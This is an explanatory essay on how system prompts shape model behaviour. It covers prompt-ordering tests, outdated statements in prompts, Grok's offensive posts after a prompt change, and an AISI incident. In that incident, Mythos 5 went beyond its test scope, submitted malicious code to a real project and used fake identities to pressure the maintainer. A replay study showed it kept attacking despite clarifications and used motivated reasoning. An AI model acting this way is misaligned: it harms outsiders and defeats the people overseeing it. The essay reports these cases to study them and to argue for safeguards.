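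The replies in the 40 trials with the long prompt look different from that one. If the model had answered first and then worked through STAR, most of its replies should have mentioned that the car had to be there. With the Anthropic profile, none did, although Jo's program found such a mention in every reply to the short prompt. The model may have skipped STAR, or compressed it until nothing useful was left, since the long prompt set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers. The instruction "Lead with specifics, not generalities" also doesn't literally require putting the conclusion first.

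The prompts also gave the model different roles. The short one described an expert who helps people make practical decisions and considers all relevant factors. The long one told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, a role that gives it little reason to examine an errand closely. The profile mattered too, since a gap as large as 0 against 6 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two profiles worked equally well.

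With only twenty trials, a result of 30% is also compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%, and Jo used one question and one family of models. A better test of the ordering explanation would keep all 60 lines and add one telling the model to finish the STAR headings before it recommends anything. Jo suggests testing prompts of intermediate length and moving STAR to other positions.

Jo also withdrew the suggestion that the first experiment had explained InterviewMate's original answer, because that answer couldn't be reproduced reliably. Whatever caused the drop, a perfect score with ten lines didn't predict how the product would behave with 60. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a reasoning technique in a short prompt and then pastes it into a long one.

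### Statements that go out of date

A prompt can also contain something that was true when its author wrote it but later becomes false. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) tested this with a game of rock–paper–scissors, using ChatGPT and one model each from the Claude, Gemini and Grok families.

In each round, the model chose to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent was easier to beat. If it was Sam, choosing Sam gave a 70% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing. For the next 40 rounds the odds were reversed, which made Alex the better choice. In some runs the prompt included a sentence such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

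When the prompt included that sentence, all four models were less responsive to the change. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more. Letting the models reason at length had limited and inconsistent effects.

Some reluctance to switch is reasonable. If a loss is 15% likely against a weak player and 70% likely against a strong one, each loss multiplies the odds that Sam is strong by about 4.7, and five in a row multiply them by more than 2,000. But the first 40 rounds already provided a lot of evidence that Sam is weak, so a player who assumed that skill never changes would be slow to switch even without the sentence. The comparison with runs that lacked the sentence therefore matters more than the slowness itself.

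Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt compare this with people who keep following a rule after it has stopped working. If a product's system prompt described a car wash as never busy, for example, the assistant might keep telling customers so after several of them had mentioned an hour's wait. The experiment used an artificial game, so how often this happens in ordinary conversation is unknown.

### Grok in July 2025

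Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI changed the published instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. A new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the behavior on an update of "an upstream code path" late on July 7, though the new instruction looks like the obvious cause. The company removed the old code responsible, reworked the system and published a new system prompt. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The new instruction and the code update came only days apart, so we can't tell from the timing of the posts how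 much each contributed.

If either change was responsible, the trigger lay outside the weights. But the published line is a general instruction that doesn't mention Jews or Hitler. As in the car wash argument, the specific content must have come from somewhere else, whether from Grok's training, from material it was reading on X or from what users wrote to it. Czopek thinks both the training and the material Grok drew on probably played a part.

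The instruction was also badly underspecified. A new employee told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims would assume that they still shouldn't praise Hitler, and the prompt's author presumably expected Grok to assume the same.

That same month, the newer Grok 4 filled a different gap. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such a change can alter a model's behavior quickly, without a full update. A prompt change can therefore introduce a fault as quickly as it fixes one.

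### The attack on a real programmer

A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relied on AI agents to observe limits it had not stated. It was testing how well they could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

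Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people outside the exercise. AISI explains that it hadn't seemed clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make them act as intended. In several runs, an error in the task prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents misbehaved in some runs where the prompt was correct, so the error doesn't fully explain their behavior.

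Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Perhaps it just didn't know they were real, in which case telling it so should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. With each version, they either let the model resume its task or asked it directly about the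 maintainer and the scope of the test.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them in the summary, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. The facts alone had made no difference, but the explicit ban sharply reduced attacks, to 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

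In the car wash studies, stating the missing fact usually led models to the right action, and the fact helped accomplish the errand. In the replay, the relevant fact conflicted with the assigned task, and Mythos 5 continued anyway. Giving the wrong answer despite having the relevant thought meant only a short walk for a car owner in the car wash studies, but it led to an attempted crime in the replay.

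All the added statements, including the ban, were in a summary of the model's own earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would more often appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where they might have had more effect, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The direct question may also have prompted some of the good judgement. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person draws attention to harm, just as warning that a question has a catch draws attention to the catch. When they attacked, the models tested considered possible harm at any point in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The results also depended on the question's wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still attacked in cases where they answered yes. For three other models, the gap between answers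 and actions nearly disappeared.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90% of its replies, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character, though human programmers who use AI tools keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, in any model's replies, favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect because they had no access to the training details.

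They also ran 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so these results can't show whether their better behavior reflects better judgement or only better detection of tests.

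### Trained judgement and written rules

The large companies try to train good judgement into the weights, and they also write down what they want. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents about how the companies' models should behave, and both companies use them in training. The constitution relies more on values and judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. The Model Spec gives more space to specific rules and defaults, and ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in order of authority.

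The argument for training is that no prompt can list every requirement. Yang and colleagues had only 20 requirements per task, and stating nearly all of them already lowered performance. Models guessed conditional requirements least often, and those are also the hardest for prompt writers to foresee. AISI didn't think to forbid fake identities, and a list written after that incident would probably miss whatever an agent tries next. A model wouldn't need the list if it understood why a test shouldn't harm outsiders.

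An advantage of written instructions is that people can read them. Czopek could quote the new line in Grok's prompt because xAI had published it, whereas nobody can quote the part of Mythos 5's weights that made it discount evidence about its target. A developer can also delete one line of a prompt and rerun the same test to see what changes, but removing one lesson from a trained model is difficult and may disturb others. Written rules can also settle matters of preference, such as a company's refund policy, that a model could not infer through good judgement alone.

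Training a model on a written document doesn't fully combine these advantages, because developers can't tell from the text how well the model learned it. In the experiment by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, a few contrary examples stopped a model from following its charter, though it could still explain the charter well. Mythos 5 likewise gave good answers about an attack that it went on to carry out. To find out whether a model has adopted a rule, developers have to watch how it behaves.

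For most products, it makes sense to leave ordinary matters to the model's defaults, if tests show those defaults are good, and to use the limited space in the prompt for what is specific to the product. An important prohibition belongs in the prompt even if it seems too obvious to state. In AISI's replay, a short ban reduced the attacks from all 25 runs to 3.

### Testing and enforcing a prompt

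Suppose a chain of car washes wants an assistant that gives customers directions and handles complaints. Its developer has found that asking the model to state the customer's goal first improves the advice. The developer should test that instruction inside the complete system prompt, with the rules about tone and length and the customer records that the product will use. The tests should also cover several typical customers, because Jo's two user profiles produced different results with every other line unchanged.

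The tests also need cases where a rule should not apply, such as a customer who only wants a gift card. Prohibitions need such cases too. If the prompt forbids discussing legal claims, a customer who asks for the head office's address should still get it.

After each model update, the developer should run all the tests again, even if the prompt hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking unstated requirements as well as stated ones, since the unstated ones are more likely to deteriorate. If the old version always mentioned opening hours without being told, the new one may need a line about them in the prompt. An update can also make a line unnecessary, and removing that line leaves the model with fewer instructions to follow.

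An assistant that passes these tests with no wrong answers in 100 trials could still have a true error rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). With 10,000 similar questions a day, that would mean up to 300 wrong answers a day. That error rate may be tolerable for directions to a car wash but not for payments or access to other people's computers.

When a single failure would be serious, the software around the model should enforce the limit. The prompt can tell the assistant never to refund more than $50, but the payment system should also reject any larger refund. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its incident that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It is adding finer controls on internet access to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

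Such controls work best on actions that a program can recognize, such as a payment or a connection to an outside server. They do little to prevent bad advice. A payment system can refuse a $500 refund, but it can't detect that the assistant has told a customer to walk to the car wash.
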